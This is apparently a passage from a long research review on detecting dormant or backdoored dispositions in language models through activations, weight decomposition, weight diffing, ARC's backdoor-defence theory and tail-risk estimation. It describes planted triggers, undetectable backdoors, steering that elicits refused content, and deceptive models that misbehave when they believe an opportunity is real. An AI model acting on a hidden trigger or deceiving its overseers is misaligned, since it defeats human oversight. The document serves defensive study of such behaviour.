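The theorem has conditions that large models may not meet. The directions must differ by some minimum angle, the responses can't be too steep, and measurement errors must be small. The guarantee also covers only points within a chosen distance of the origin, so it doesn't apply to thresholds farther out. More seriously, the function must be close to a sum of separate responses. In a deep network, each layer's output feeds the next, so the effect of one feature can depend on another in ways such a sum can't express.

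*Deep causal transcoding* comes close to the required form by fitting a shallow network to the effects of interventions on ten or more layers of a language model. The directions to which the shallow network responds work well for steering. But applying Liu's guarantee would require showing that the approximation is accurate throughout the region, including where nobody has tried an intervention. A fit to other interventions could miss a dormant response.

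### Activations that no input produces

A push can also produce behaviour that no input could. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term *hidden pathways* for parts of a network that are inactive on natural inputs but affect behaviour when an intervention activates them. Some of these pathways may have a trigger, but others may be accidents of the weights that no input can activate, like the unused direction in the toy network that Makelov and colleagues built.

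Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. They set each pathway's threshold above the highest value any test prompt reached, so the pathways were silent on all the prompts. They then trained interventions to change an answer, for example from "he" to "she". On this pronoun task, when the pathways pushed individual units outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of the successful interventions worked mainly through the planted pathways.

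This is good evidence that optimisation can find silent pathways. However, the researchers had specified which answer the search should change and had built the pathways to influence that answer, so finding an unknown behaviour would be harder.

It was also hard to tell which successes depended on a hidden pathway. Distance to the nearest natural activation, used as a sign of a hidden pathway, gave AUROCs of only 0.21 to 0.46 on the pronoun task, worse than guessing. Liu and Chen did better by restricting later units to their normal ranges and measuring how much of the effect disappeared. This gave AUROCs of 0.82 or more when a pathway pushed individual units outside those ranges, but only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. A variant that also checked combinations helped only in some cases.

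Even with a perfect version of this test, an auditor could not determine whether any input could activate the pathway. A real trigger missing from the sample might also push later units outside their sampled ranges. The test would then flag both a pathway that no input can reach and one that a future input will activate.

The most convincing way to show that an activation is reachable is to find a prompt that produces it. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) describes a search for prompts that move the activations of Pythia-12B along 50 random directions at each of seven layers. Some directions were much easier to reach than others, and the middle layers were the hardest. But a failed search doesn't show that a direction is unreachable. If the trigger is the answer to an unsolved cryptographic puzzle, a prompt exists, but the search has no realistic chance of finding it.

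Certification has to account for which activations inputs can produce. Showing that no activation leads to the forbidden behaviour would prove that no input does, but almost any capable model would fail this test. Mack and Turner found vectors that made an ordinary chat model, with no planted backdoor, give bomb-making instructions that it normally refused to give. A model that can write code almost certainly has some activation that would make it write insecure code. A complete search of activation space would therefore flag safe and dangerous models alike. To separate them, the search would have to cover all the activations that inputs can produce and only those, and nobody knows how to describe that set for a large model.

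## Can the weights show what the activations hide?

The weights must contain every disposition a model has, including those that no input has triggered. Without running the twin networks, an auditor can tell from the outgoing weight which one is dangerous, and can work out the trigger from the other weights, since only (1, 1) can switch the hidden unit on.

In a large model, a single weight rarely means anything, so researchers try to break the weights into larger parts that people can understand. If they need sampled inputs to do so, they may miss dispositions that those inputs don't trigger, just as activation-based methods can.

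### Structure that the model ignores

Another reason to look beyond activations doesn't involve rare triggers. A method that decomposes activations without checking how later layers use them can find structure that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model receives two numbers that always lie on a complicated curve in the data, but it processes each number independently. The curve will show up in the activations, and a researcher may conclude that the model has learned the relationship.

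Suppose a layer uses ten hidden units to approximate $x^2$. The next layer reads only the one direction in which the ten units add up to $x^2$, and the other nine directions are by-products. The outgoing weights give the direction that matters, which can't be identified from the activations alone.

Defenders of SAEs reply that one can steer along a suspected feature and see whether the output changes. This is a reasonable way to weed out false positives, but it requires a candidate feature, so it can't help with a direction that the SAE never found.

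A silent direction is the converse of unused structure, since the model could use it but the method doesn't detect it. Recording more layers helps with unused structure by showing more of what the model does with an activation, but it doesn't help with silent directions because the twins' activations match at every layer.

Gradients can reveal differences that activations don't. A gradient measures how much the output would change if an activation changed slightly. In the toy network, the gradient with respect to the hidden unit $h$ is the unit's outgoing weight, so it differs between the twins even on ordinary inputs. But the gradient with respect to the unit's pre-ReLU value is zero in both twins on those inputs, because the unit is below its threshold.

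### Taking the weights apart

*Parameter decomposition* starts from the weights themselves. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all of a network's weights as one long list $\theta$ and look for components that add up to it:

$$\theta = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C.$$

Ideally, each component is one mechanism. If one component stored the fact that the sky is blue, removing it would change the model's answers about the sky but not its other answers.

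For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It keeps the components with the highest scores, runs the network with only those, and adjusts them until the output matches the original. Two further penalties make the components add up to the real weights and keep each one simple, so that it involves few directions in few layers. The method needs careful tuning and takes a lot of computation, because every component is as long as the full list of weights. The largest networks that Braun and colleagues decomposed had about 100,000 weights and approximated 100 simple functions with 50 neurons.

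*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) does this with less computation by splitting each weight matrix into pieces of the form $u v^\top$. Each piece takes an activation's component along $v$ and outputs a proportional amount along $u$. For every piece and every input, a small trained function predicts an importance $g$ between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each piece by a random number between $g$ and 1 and requires the output to stay the same. A piece with $g = 1$ is left unchanged, while one with $g = 0$ may shrink by any amount. A penalty also pushes every $g$ towards zero, so $g$ should stay high only where removing the piece would change the output.

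Because the pieces must add up to the real weights, the method can't keep producing finer ones the way an SAE can. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with a layer that passes two numbers through unchanged. The method found two pieces and left the others practically empty.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a successor method to a complete but small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. The method adds an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant pieces of the weights to remove. This guards against a decomposition that works like a lookup table, with a made-up component for each training text. The method split 24 of the model's matrices into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of these were "alive", and on average 205 mattered at any one token. Many had a recognisable function, such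 as tracking unclosed brackets. The researchers rewrote one piece that responded to the start of an emoticon, which made the model much more likely to finish emoticons with the "o" of a surprised face.

### Stored but never labelled

All three versions measure importance by running sampled inputs. If no sampled input triggers a mechanism, removing it changes none of the outputs, and the penalty pushes its importance to zero. The mechanism is still in the decomposition, since the parts must add up to the original weights, but nothing marks it as worth examining.

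It may even end up under an innocent label. The dangerous toy network has outgoing weights (1, 1, 10). A helpful decomposition would be

$$(1, 0, 0) + (0, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 10),$$

which puts the dangerous weight in a piece of its own. But $(1, 0, 10) + (0, 1, 0)$ has the same sum and works just as well on the sample, where the 10 always multiplies zero. A researcher who looked at when the piece (1, 0, 10) matters would conclude that it copies $x_1$. The adversary doesn't prevent this, because it chooses which pieces to remove and not which inputs to try.

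A piece counted as alive only if its average importance exceeded one in a million. In the 67-million-parameter model, nearly 29,000 pieces were dead by this standard. Most of them are probably spare capacity, but a piece that was essential at one token in a billion would also count as dead, even if the sample included that token. Each matrix also had a remainder that the pieces failed to capture, and Bushnaq and colleagues defined its importance as zero.

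This is still an improvement on an SAE. The twins have different weights, so their decompositions must differ somewhere, and an auditor has a complete inventory to search. The auditor could measure the unlabelled parts and study the largest first. But the labels would also have to hold for inputs outside the sample, and the decomposition isn't yet accurate enough on ordinary text. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces that seemed to matter at each token, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after roughly a tenth of its training. A long enough search also turned up supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal changed the output drastically.

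Braun and colleagues hope that parameter decomposition will make mechanistic anomaly detection easier. A monitor could raise an alarm when a component that never mattered in training begins to matter. In the toy network, removing (0, 0, 10) on the trigger changes the output from 7 to 2, which is easy to notice. The monitor would have to remove the component to test it, because a function that predicts importance would have learned from inputs on which this component never mattered. If the dangerous weight is part of (1, 0, 10) instead, the monitor raises no alarm, because that component matters whenever $x_1$ is 1.

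### Layers without thresholds

Developers could instead build networks whose weights are easier to read. In a *bilinear* layer, two matrices each transform the input $x$, and the layer multiplies the results entry by entry, as $(Wx) \odot (Vx)$. There is no ReLU or similar function. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, show that one can write any chosen output of such a layer exactly as

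$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i \cdot x)^2,$$

where standard algebra gives the directions $v_i$ and strengths $\lambda_i$ from the weights alone.

Without a threshold, a mechanism has nowhere to hide from this calculation. Suppose a bilinear version of the toy network outputs $x_1 + x_2 + w x_1 x_2$, again with $w = 10$ in the dangerous twin. The last term is

$$10\,x_1 x_2 = 5\left(\frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{2}}\right)^2 - 5\left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt{2}}\right)^2.$$

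The two parts cancel on the three ordinary inputs, so the output looks harmless. But the parts have strengths of 5 and −5, while in the clean twin both strengths are 0. An auditor can see this difference without trying any input.

Pearce and colleagues did something similar with a public challenge to work out the secret rule by which a classifier labelled pictures of handwritten digits. Earlier solvers had needed the dataset and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear model on the same task and found one direction with a large strength. It compared each picture with a particular image of a "1", and this comparison was the secret rule.

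The weights of an image classifier are easy to interpret because its inputs are pixels and its outputs are named classes. For language models, Pearce and colleagues used SAEs to find a layer's input and output features, then calculated from the weights how those features interact. One circuit they found reverses the sentiment of the next word after "not". This analysis omits any feature missing from the SAE's dictionary. They also describe a way to rank a layer's directions without using any features, which they demonstrated on a digit classifier.

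The calculation covers one layer at a time and works only for models with bilinear layers. Developers could adopt these layers with only a slight loss in performance compared with the best alternatives. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) presents evidence that fine-tuning on a small amount of data can turn an existing language model into a bilinear one. Auditing a model this way would be risky because the fine-tuning data would probably not include the trigger. The conversion might therefore change or remove a dormant mechanism, and a clean result would then describe only the converted model.

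### Subtracting the old weights

If a disposition came from fine-tuning, an auditor with the original model can subtract its weights from the fine-tuned model's. In the toy twins, the difference between the outgoing weights is (0, 0, 10), which is nonzero only for the hidden unit. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, apply this idea to language models with seven or eight billion parameters. For two matrices in each layer, they find the 20 output directions along which the difference is largest. They then record how strongly activations align with each direction in ordinary conversations, and flag any input that falls outside the normal range.

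Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on nine kinds of backdoored model, each of which complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. On eight of them, it flagged 93% to 100% of triggered cases by the end of the model's answer, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. On the ninth, it flagged only 27% before the model began to answer and 67% by the end. They suspect detection was worse there because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations, which would have widened the normal range. Detection improved greatly with other trigger words.

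Five of these models had backdoors planted through poisoned human feedback. The monitor caught at least 98.7% of triggered cases in each, while a method based on the size of the activation difference caught between 11.5% and 97.4%. The weights seem to have helped by identifying which directions to monitor. The monitor did less well on a model trained to forget hazardous knowledge, flagging only 36% of questions about the forgotten material. But changing the activations along these kinds of directions restored 77% of that model's original performance on a hazardous biology test, so the directions can also help expose an ability that is no longer visible.

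Zhong and Raghunathan prove that the false-alarm rate after $n$ ordinary inputs is at most about $2t/n$, where $t$ is the number of directions. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so about 256,000 inputs are enough to bring the rate below 1%. They have no such bound on missed triggers. A disposition that fine-tuning added must be somewhere in the difference between the original and fine-tuned weights, even if it doesn't show in the activations on ordinary examples, but it may not be among the 20 largest directions of a matrix that has thousands.

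Understanding a model before release still requires data. To learn what the directions meant, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through the model and looked at those with the most extreme activations along each direction. They found, for instance, that fine-tuning had given one of the Qwen models a tendency to use emoji, and confirmed this by testing it. They acknowledge that this kind of audit can't find a backdoor if none of the conversations contains the trigger. The method also requires the original model's weights, to subtract from the fine-tuned ones. When they analysed the fine-tuned weights alone, detection ranged from perfect to almost random, depending on the model.

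| Method | Where data comes back in | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution-based decomposition | deciding which components matter | about 100,000 weights |
| Stochastic decomposition | deciding which pieces matter | about 102,000 weights, plus a single layer of GPT-2 Small |
| Adversarial decomposition | deciding which pieces matter | 67 million parameters |
| Bilinear layers | finding features in language models | language models built with such layers |
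| Comparison of weights | setting normal ranges and interpreting directions | about 8 billion parameters |

### Do weights mean anything by themselves?

One objection is that interpreting weights still requires data, because weights have no meaning until one knows what they act on. Suppose the toy network's inputs stand for "the user is a nurse" and "the question is about a dose", and a high output makes the model give a detailed answer. The hidden unit is then useful. But if the inputs stand for "the year is 2027" and "the task is to write code", and a high output makes the model insert a security hole, the same weights implement a backdoor.

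The Alignment Research Center raises the related difficulty that some weights may have no explanation except that training tuned them to match an average in the data. In a chess program, for example, the relative value of a queen and a pawn reflects how games tend to go, and inspecting the number would not reveal why it is right.

Despite these limits, an auditor could in principle start at the two ends of a language model, where the weights have known meanings, and work inwards. The first matrix assigns a list of numbers to each token, and the last turns activations into scores for tokens. The digit classifier shows that working inwards can succeed across one layer, but it is much harder across dozens, which is why researchers keep turning to sampled text.

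The other objection is about computing time, and it would remain even if every weight had a clear meaning. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient inspection of the finished weights can detect (cited in Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*).

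### When a defender can win

Christiano and colleagues, who did this work at ARC, therefore give the defender an easier task. The defender sees the whole function and also one particular input, and has to decide whether that input is the trigger. This is monitoring, not certifying. They define it as a game:

1. An attacker chooses a distribution $D$ of inputs and a normal function $f$ from some class. The functions answer only yes or no.
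2. Chance draws a trigger $x^*$ from $D$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on the trigger, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs from $D$.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The trigger has to be random. An attacker who could choose it freely could make the altered version indistinguishable from the original, and no defender could do better than guess.

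With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning depends on the *VC dimension* of the class, which measures how flexible its functions are. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which they can produce every possible pattern of answers. That chance is roughly 1 minus a constant times $\varepsilon$ times the VC dimension, and never less than a half. So the defender almost always wins if $\varepsilon$ is far smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

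Rarer triggers are therefore easier to catch once they arrive, although they are harder to find in testing. The defender collects the suspect function's answers on a few random inputs, few enough that they probably include none of the altered ones. The defender then learns a new function from these answers and compares the two functions on the suspicious input. Repeating this with fresh samples and taking a majority vote makes the result reliable. In the toy example, a network trained afresh on the three ordinary inputs would most naturally give 2 for (1, 1), while the dangerous network gives 7.

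The general version of this defence takes far too long to run. For practical defenders, whose computing time may grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, Christiano and colleagues prove the following:

| Class of function | Can an efficient defender win? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from random examples | yes | sufficiently small $\varepsilon$ |
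| Decision trees of moderate size | yes, very quickly | uniformly random inputs and sufficiently small $\varepsilon$ |
| All circuits of moderate size | no | two standard kinds of cryptographic tool exist |

"Moderate" means polynomial in the length of the input. For these circuits, an efficient defender does hardly better than guessing, even when given the trigger. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no efficient defence works for every network. It is not known whether the same is true of shallow circuits, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

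### Rare answers at the end of long paths

The defence for decision trees is the most interesting for interpretability, because it is based on how the function reaches its answer. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at each step until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. The defender follows the suspicious input's path through the tree and raises an alarm if the path is unusually long.

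Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and $\varepsilon$ is $2^{-60}$. A random input reaches any given leaf at depth 30 or more with probability at most $2^{-30}$. With 1,000 leaves at most, it reaches any leaf that deep in the original tree less than once in a million tries. The trigger reaches one leaf in the original tree and another in the backdoored tree, and the trees disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves. For that set of inputs to have probability as small as $2^{-60}$, the depths of the two leaves must add up to at least 60. The original path is almost certainly shorter than 30 steps, so the backdoored path must be longer than 30, which the defender notices without having to sample any inputs.

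Christiano and colleagues report an obstacle, found by Thomas Read, to doing the same with a network by watching for any unit that receives an unusual combination of signals. In the example, a clean formula outputs "yes" if the last two bits of its input are both 1. A backdoored formula also outputs "yes" when every bit is 1 except the last. Written plainly, the backdoored formula has a part that checks for the long run of ones and almost never turns on. But one can rewrite it so that every gate receives each possible combination of signals at least an eighth of the time.

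With 40 bits, the trigger is one input in about a trillion, and no gate does anything unusual on that input. This is worse than a silent direction, which becomes active on the trigger. Rewriting the formula before inspecting it might help, but a defender would need to know which rewriting to use.

### Attackers, accidents and ordinary training

It is debatable how far these results apply to a model that becomes deceptive by accident. The theorem on circuits is about what a clever attacker can build. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their cryptographic construction. A developer also has the training data and can watch the training, which may make up for what they can't learn from the finished weights.

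But a network can be hard to read without cryptography. Christiano and colleagues consider it much more plausible that training obfuscates a model in this looser sense. The record of weight-based methods gives this worry some support, since they have not completely and accurately decomposed even a model of 67 million parameters. When someone downloads weights from a stranger, there may also be a real attacker, in which case the theorem applies directly.

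The encouraging theorems are no easier to transfer, because they assume a random trigger, whereas a deceptive model's trigger would come from its training and its own reasoning. A defence that learns new functions and takes a vote over their outputs is also suspect here, as Christiano and colleagues point out, because a similar learning process produced the deceptive model. If the new functions all learned to misbehave at the same opportunity, they would all give the wrong output and the vote would not reveal it.

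They are more hopeful about defences that examine a model's mechanism, such as the one for decision trees. A model that checks whether it is still in training must have some mechanism for doing so, and a defender might recognise that mechanism whatever process created it. But such a defence must rely on a property that trained networks have and obfuscated circuits lack. The defence for decision trees relies on the fact that a very rare answer needs a long path, and nobody has yet found a similar property in language models.

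## Can heuristic explanations predict behaviour that no sample has shown?

ARC hopes to calculate the probability that a model will do something catastrophic, even when no known input makes it do so. It would use a *heuristic explanation*, which estimates a network's behaviour from its structure rather than from sampled outputs, without proving the estimate correct. Like parameter decomposition, this approach starts from the weights, but it would produce a probability instead of a list of the network's parts.

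The small network with the hidden unit $h$ shows how an estimate can go beyond the sample. Suppose the three sampled inputs are equally common, so each entry is 1 a third of the time. If we assume the two entries are independent, the chance that both are 1 is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. When both are 1, the weights give an output of 7 in the dangerous twin and 2 in the harmless one. The estimate therefore covers an input that nobody has tried, and it distinguishes the twins. But the 1/9 could be badly wrong, because something in the world might prevent both entries from being 1 together.

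This estimate follows the *presumption of independence*, the rule that two quantities count as unrelated until someone finds a reason why they are connected. A heuristic explanation combines such presumptions with the structure that researchers have found in the network. Unlike the conclusion of a valid proof, its result can change when someone discovers a new connection.

### Twenty rare features

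In its 2024 post on tail risk, the Alignment Research Center imagines an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest something like building a doomsday device. A second network, the *catastrophe detector*, outputs 1 if a suggestion would cause large-scale harm and 0 if not. The detector might be a weaker but trusted AI system given much more time per suggestion. It would be too slow to check everything the assistant suggests in use, but developers could use it in training.

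Suppose the detector outputs 1 only when a suggestion is extreme in 20 particular ways at once, and each of these requires a feature in the assistant that is active on 1% of inputs. If the 20 features are independent, the probability of catastrophe is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^{20} = 10^{-40}.$$

If 20 features are each active on 1% of inputs, independently of one another, the probability that all 20 are active together is 10^-40. No sample could be large enough to measure this probability directly, but a few thousand inputs are enough to measure each feature's 1% rate. However, this estimate assumes independence. If all 20 features respond to the same rare topic and are always active together, the probability is 1%.

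A rough estimate can still be useful. ARC argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for a benign model to take by accident, while a deceptive model would sometimes mistake a test for a real opportunity and act on purpose. Even if it made this mistake on only one in a trillion inputs, its probability of catastrophe would be far higher than a benign model's, and an estimate that was wrong by a factor of a thousand might still reveal the difference. The argument fails if the model knows of harmful actions that the detector has no chance of recognising.

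Measuring the features separately also requires each one to appear in the sample. If one of the 20 features depends on a silent direction, its measured frequency is zero, which makes the product zero. ARC therefore wants to calculate the frequencies from the weights.

### From one layer to the next

The method in the 2024 post treats the assistant and the detector as one long network that outputs 1 or 0. It starts with a simplified description of the input distribution and works out what the first layer would do to it. The result is usually too complicated to write down exactly, so the method replaces it with the closest description of the same simple kind, then moves on to the next layer. The estimate is the probability of a 1 under the final description.

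The first kind of description ARC proposes is a Gaussian, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. It consists of an average for each entry of the activation and a covariance for each pair of entries, which measures how the two vary together. After each layer, the method calculates the new averages and covariances and discards everything else.

In the toy network, $h$ is active when $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds 1.5. If the entries are independent and each is 1 a third of the time, their sum has a mean of 2/3 and a standard deviation of 2/3. A Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation exceeds 1.5 about 10.6% of the time, close to the 1/9 calculated above. The sampled entries are not quite independent, since they are never both 1. Including their covariance of −1/9 lowers the estimate to 3.9%, still well above zero, because a Gaussian assigns some probability to regions that no sample has reached.

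By contrast, a Gaussian fitted to the recorded hidden activations, where $h$ is always 0, would assign zero probability to $h$ being active. The method can anticipate the trigger only because it calculates activations from the inputs and the weights.

However, Gaussians describe rare features poorly. Suppose a feature has strength 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. The Gaussian with the same average and variance reaches 1 with a probability of about $10^{-23}$. This underestimate would be serious if the feature were one of the 20 needed for a catastrophe.

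### A sparse autoencoder without a sample

ARC's second kind of description handles rare features better. It treats an activation as a sum $\sum_j a_j v_j$, where each $v_j$ is a direction and each strength $a_j$ is drawn independently from its own distribution. It can therefore represent a feature that is absent 99% of the time and strong otherwise.

This resembles an SAE's dictionary, but ARC's modified SAE learns each layer's directions from the description of the previous layer. It is trained to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly one distribution describes another. ARC derived a bound on this divergence that can be calculated by formula, without sampling activations. The loss therefore accounts for events too rare to appear in any sample.

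However, the KL divergence is an average, so a "lethality" feature would hardly affect it. Suppose the true probability of such a feature is $10^{-12}$ and the description puts it at $10^{-24}$. This underestimate by a factor of a trillion adds less than $3 \times 10^{-11}$ to the divergence. Describing how the model handles commas slightly better would probably reduce the divergence more than correcting this error. ARC wants a loss that gives more weight to differences affecting the probability of catastrophe, and describes finding one as a major open question.

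### Rare tokens in small transformers

Wu and Hilton (ICLR 2025) tested simpler methods on real language models. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial input distributions. One distribution consisted of random hexadecimal characters, and another of "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation. They estimated how often a particular token would be the model's most likely next token.

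The researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution to measure the true probabilities of its output tokens. They picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so simple sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling (two versions) | searches for inputs that produce the token and corrects for having searched | best |
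| Recombination | splits recorded activations into two parts and mixes parts from different inputs | second |
| Gaussian fit | fits a curve to the gap between the token's score and the highest score | barely better than a constant guess |

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that makes the token more likely. If an input is a thousand times as likely under the new distribution as under the original, each success with it counts as a thousandth of a success. Of the two versions, the one that treated each input position separately did better on the smaller models, while the one that could account for interactions between positions did better on the larger ones.

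The recombination method takes the activations just before the model's output and splits each one into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It assumes the two parts are independent, so it pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The estimate is the share of synthetic activations that would produce the token.

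The winning method searches for inputs that produce the rare output. ARC wants to avoid this search because such inputs may be impossible to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Finding an input with a given hash should be infeasible, but anyone can estimate the probability of that hash as $2^{-256}$ by treating the output as random. Recombination needs no such input, but it depends on sampled activations. In the toy network it would only combine zeros for $h$, so it would miss the trigger.

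Using the same benchmark, Parulekar and Liu found in 2026 that importance sampling often gave the rarest tokens a probability of zero. Recombination avoided zeros but tended to overestimate probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an auditor would not have.

Parulekar and Liu's method starts with a population of activations, then repeatedly keeps those closest to producing the token and replaces the rest with altered copies of the survivors. If half survive at each of 30 stages, the estimate is $2^{-30}$, about one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, the method did better than recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, recombination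 did better because its errors were mostly overestimates, which an auditor looking for catastrophic risks would probably prefer. Their method also relies on a distribution fitted to sampled activations, and Parulekar and Liu traced some of its worst underestimates to a poor fit in the tails.

All of these experiments concern a single token, and Wu and Hilton note that anyone worried about a particular token could filter it out. A real catastrophe would probably involve long outputs or many actions. In principle the same definitions can cover such cases, for example by counting an output as harmful if another model classifies it as containing a bug, but neither paper tested the methods on anything so complicated.

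### Not assuming that the unseen resembles the seen

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now calls the estimates it wants *mechanistic*. The term has no formal definition, but in 2026 an ARC researcher gave a working rule that one should never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to the parts of a model as well as the whole. If two neurons were correlated on 100 inputs, someone using a mechanistic method cannot assume that they are correlated in general.

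The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the rule with a network whose structure initially suggests an average output of 0. Suppose the network takes 20 bits as input and outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling gives an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimate is only $100/2^{20}$, or about 0.0001, because it includes the 100 known outputs and leaves the estimate for the other million or so inputs at 0.

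If the network outputs 1 every time, this estimate is very poor. ARC responds that there must then be a short explanation of why, and that the estimator should receive it. The rule makes more sense if 1 stands for good behaviour. When a deceptive model passes 100 tests, the results are no evidence of how it will behave in other situations, and a mechanistic estimate does not treat them as evidence.

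ARC's *matching sampling principle* says that following this rule need not make estimates worse. Let $M(x)$ be the network's output and $G$ the estimate of its average. For any type of network, according to the principle, there is a mechanistic estimator that achieves

$$\big(G - \mathbb{E}[M(x)]\big)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}[M(x)]$$

in about the time that $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network would take, if it receives a suitable explanation no longer than roughly the network's own list of weights. With 10,000 runs, for instance, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. This is the accuracy one would expect from sampling. The full version requires good answers to many randomly chosen questions about the network, since otherwise the "explanation" could simply state the average.

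The principle is a conjecture, which ARC supports with examples. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, while a simple calculation predicts 50%. Sampling would reveal the discrepancy after about 10,000 runs. One possible cause is that different parts of the circuit use the same inputs, a fact that an explanation could include. Another is that only the first ten bits matter and the circuit happens to output 1 on slightly fewer than half of their 1,024 combinations. An explanation could identify those ten bits, and the estimator could then check all 1,024 combinations in less time than sampling takes.

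To predict a dormant disposition, a method must do better than sampling, which can't predict one. ARC hopes that a method that matches sampling on every network will far outperform sampling on trained networks, which have much more structure to explain. The explanations may be as large as the networks and just as incomprehensible to people, who would see only the resulting estimates.

### Networks with random weights

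The strongest results so far come from Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and applies a function such as ReLU. The researchers estimated the average outputs of MLPs with random weights over random Gaussian inputs, without running any inputs through the networks.

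They extended the Gaussian method by tracking *cumulants*. The first cumulants are the averages and the second are the covariances. Higher ones measure how the distribution differs from a Gaussian, and keeping more of them makes the description more accurate but takes more computation. For networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight hidden layers, the method became less efficient than sampling once it kept fourth-order cumulants.

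Wu and colleagues also proved that for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the advantage grows in proportion to the network's width. Their proof covers networks with polynomial functions in place of ReLU. Nobody yet knows whether a mechanistic method can keep up with sampling as the number of layers grows without limit.

The method also did well on rare events. In networks with four hidden layers, it estimated how often a chosen value would exceed 3, using about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. Its typical error was less than 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000, and it still beat the alternatives at probabilities down to almost one in 57 million. Sampling with that many runs is worse than guessing zero for any probability below one in 5,695.

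This is good evidence that someone can calculate the probability of a rare output from the weights without observing that output. But random weights contain no learned features, and a dormant disposition is the kind of structure that training adds. An estimator that treats trained weights as random would miss it. In a small test, Wu and colleagues trained one network to imitate another using their estimates in place of sampled data. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suspect this is because their estimates are reliable only for random networks, not partly trained ones.

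Progress on trained networks has been slower. In 2025 ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer was trained. A contest that ARC launched with the competition platform AIcrowd also concerns random networks. ARC has a collection of tiny networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks, one with 432 parameters. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, said that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest of them to its own standard.

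### When two layers toss the same coin

Working through a network one layer at a time can give the wrong answer even when the network has no learned features. Thomas Read found a two-layer example. Let $g$ be a *pseudorandom* function, which follows a fixed rule but whose outputs look like coin tosses. The first layer takes an input $x$ and outputs both $x$ and $g(x)$. The second layer calculates $g(x)$ again and outputs 1 if the two results match.

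The two calculations of $g(x)$ always agree, so the true probability of a 1 is 1. But a simple description of the first layer's output can't capture how $g(x)$ depends on $x$, so the method treats $g(x)$ as a coin toss independent of $x$. It treats the second layer's calculation as another independent toss. Two such tosses agree half the time, so the method estimates 0.5.

Suppose a network produces a catastrophic output only if 40 checks of this kind succeed, each with a different pseudorandom function. The method would put the probability at $2^{-40}$, or about one in a trillion, even though catastrophe is certain. A single test would reveal the mistake, so a heuristic explanation is much worse than sampling in this case.

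ARC hopes to solve this by noticing that both layers do the same calculation and treating their results as one coin toss. This requires a description of all the layers together, but that description may give some probability to combinations of activations that no input can produce. It may then predict that a consistency check inside the network will sometimes fail when it never does.

If the description includes only possible combinations, it corresponds to some set of real inputs. It can then give catastrophe a probability above zero only if that set includes a catastrophic input, and the method was supposed to work without one. Because of these problems, ARC considers its layer-by-layer method fundamentally flawed. It expects a better method to track summary quantities, such as averages and covariances, without requiring them all to fit a single possible distribution.

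### A good estimate of an unknown trigger

Some triggers are so hard to find that no practical method can say whether they exist. ARC uses logical formulas of the following type as an example:

$$(x_1 \lor \lnot x_3 \lor x_4) \land (\lnot x_2 \lor x_3 \lor \lnot x_5) \land (x_2 \lor \lnot x_4 \lor x_5).$$

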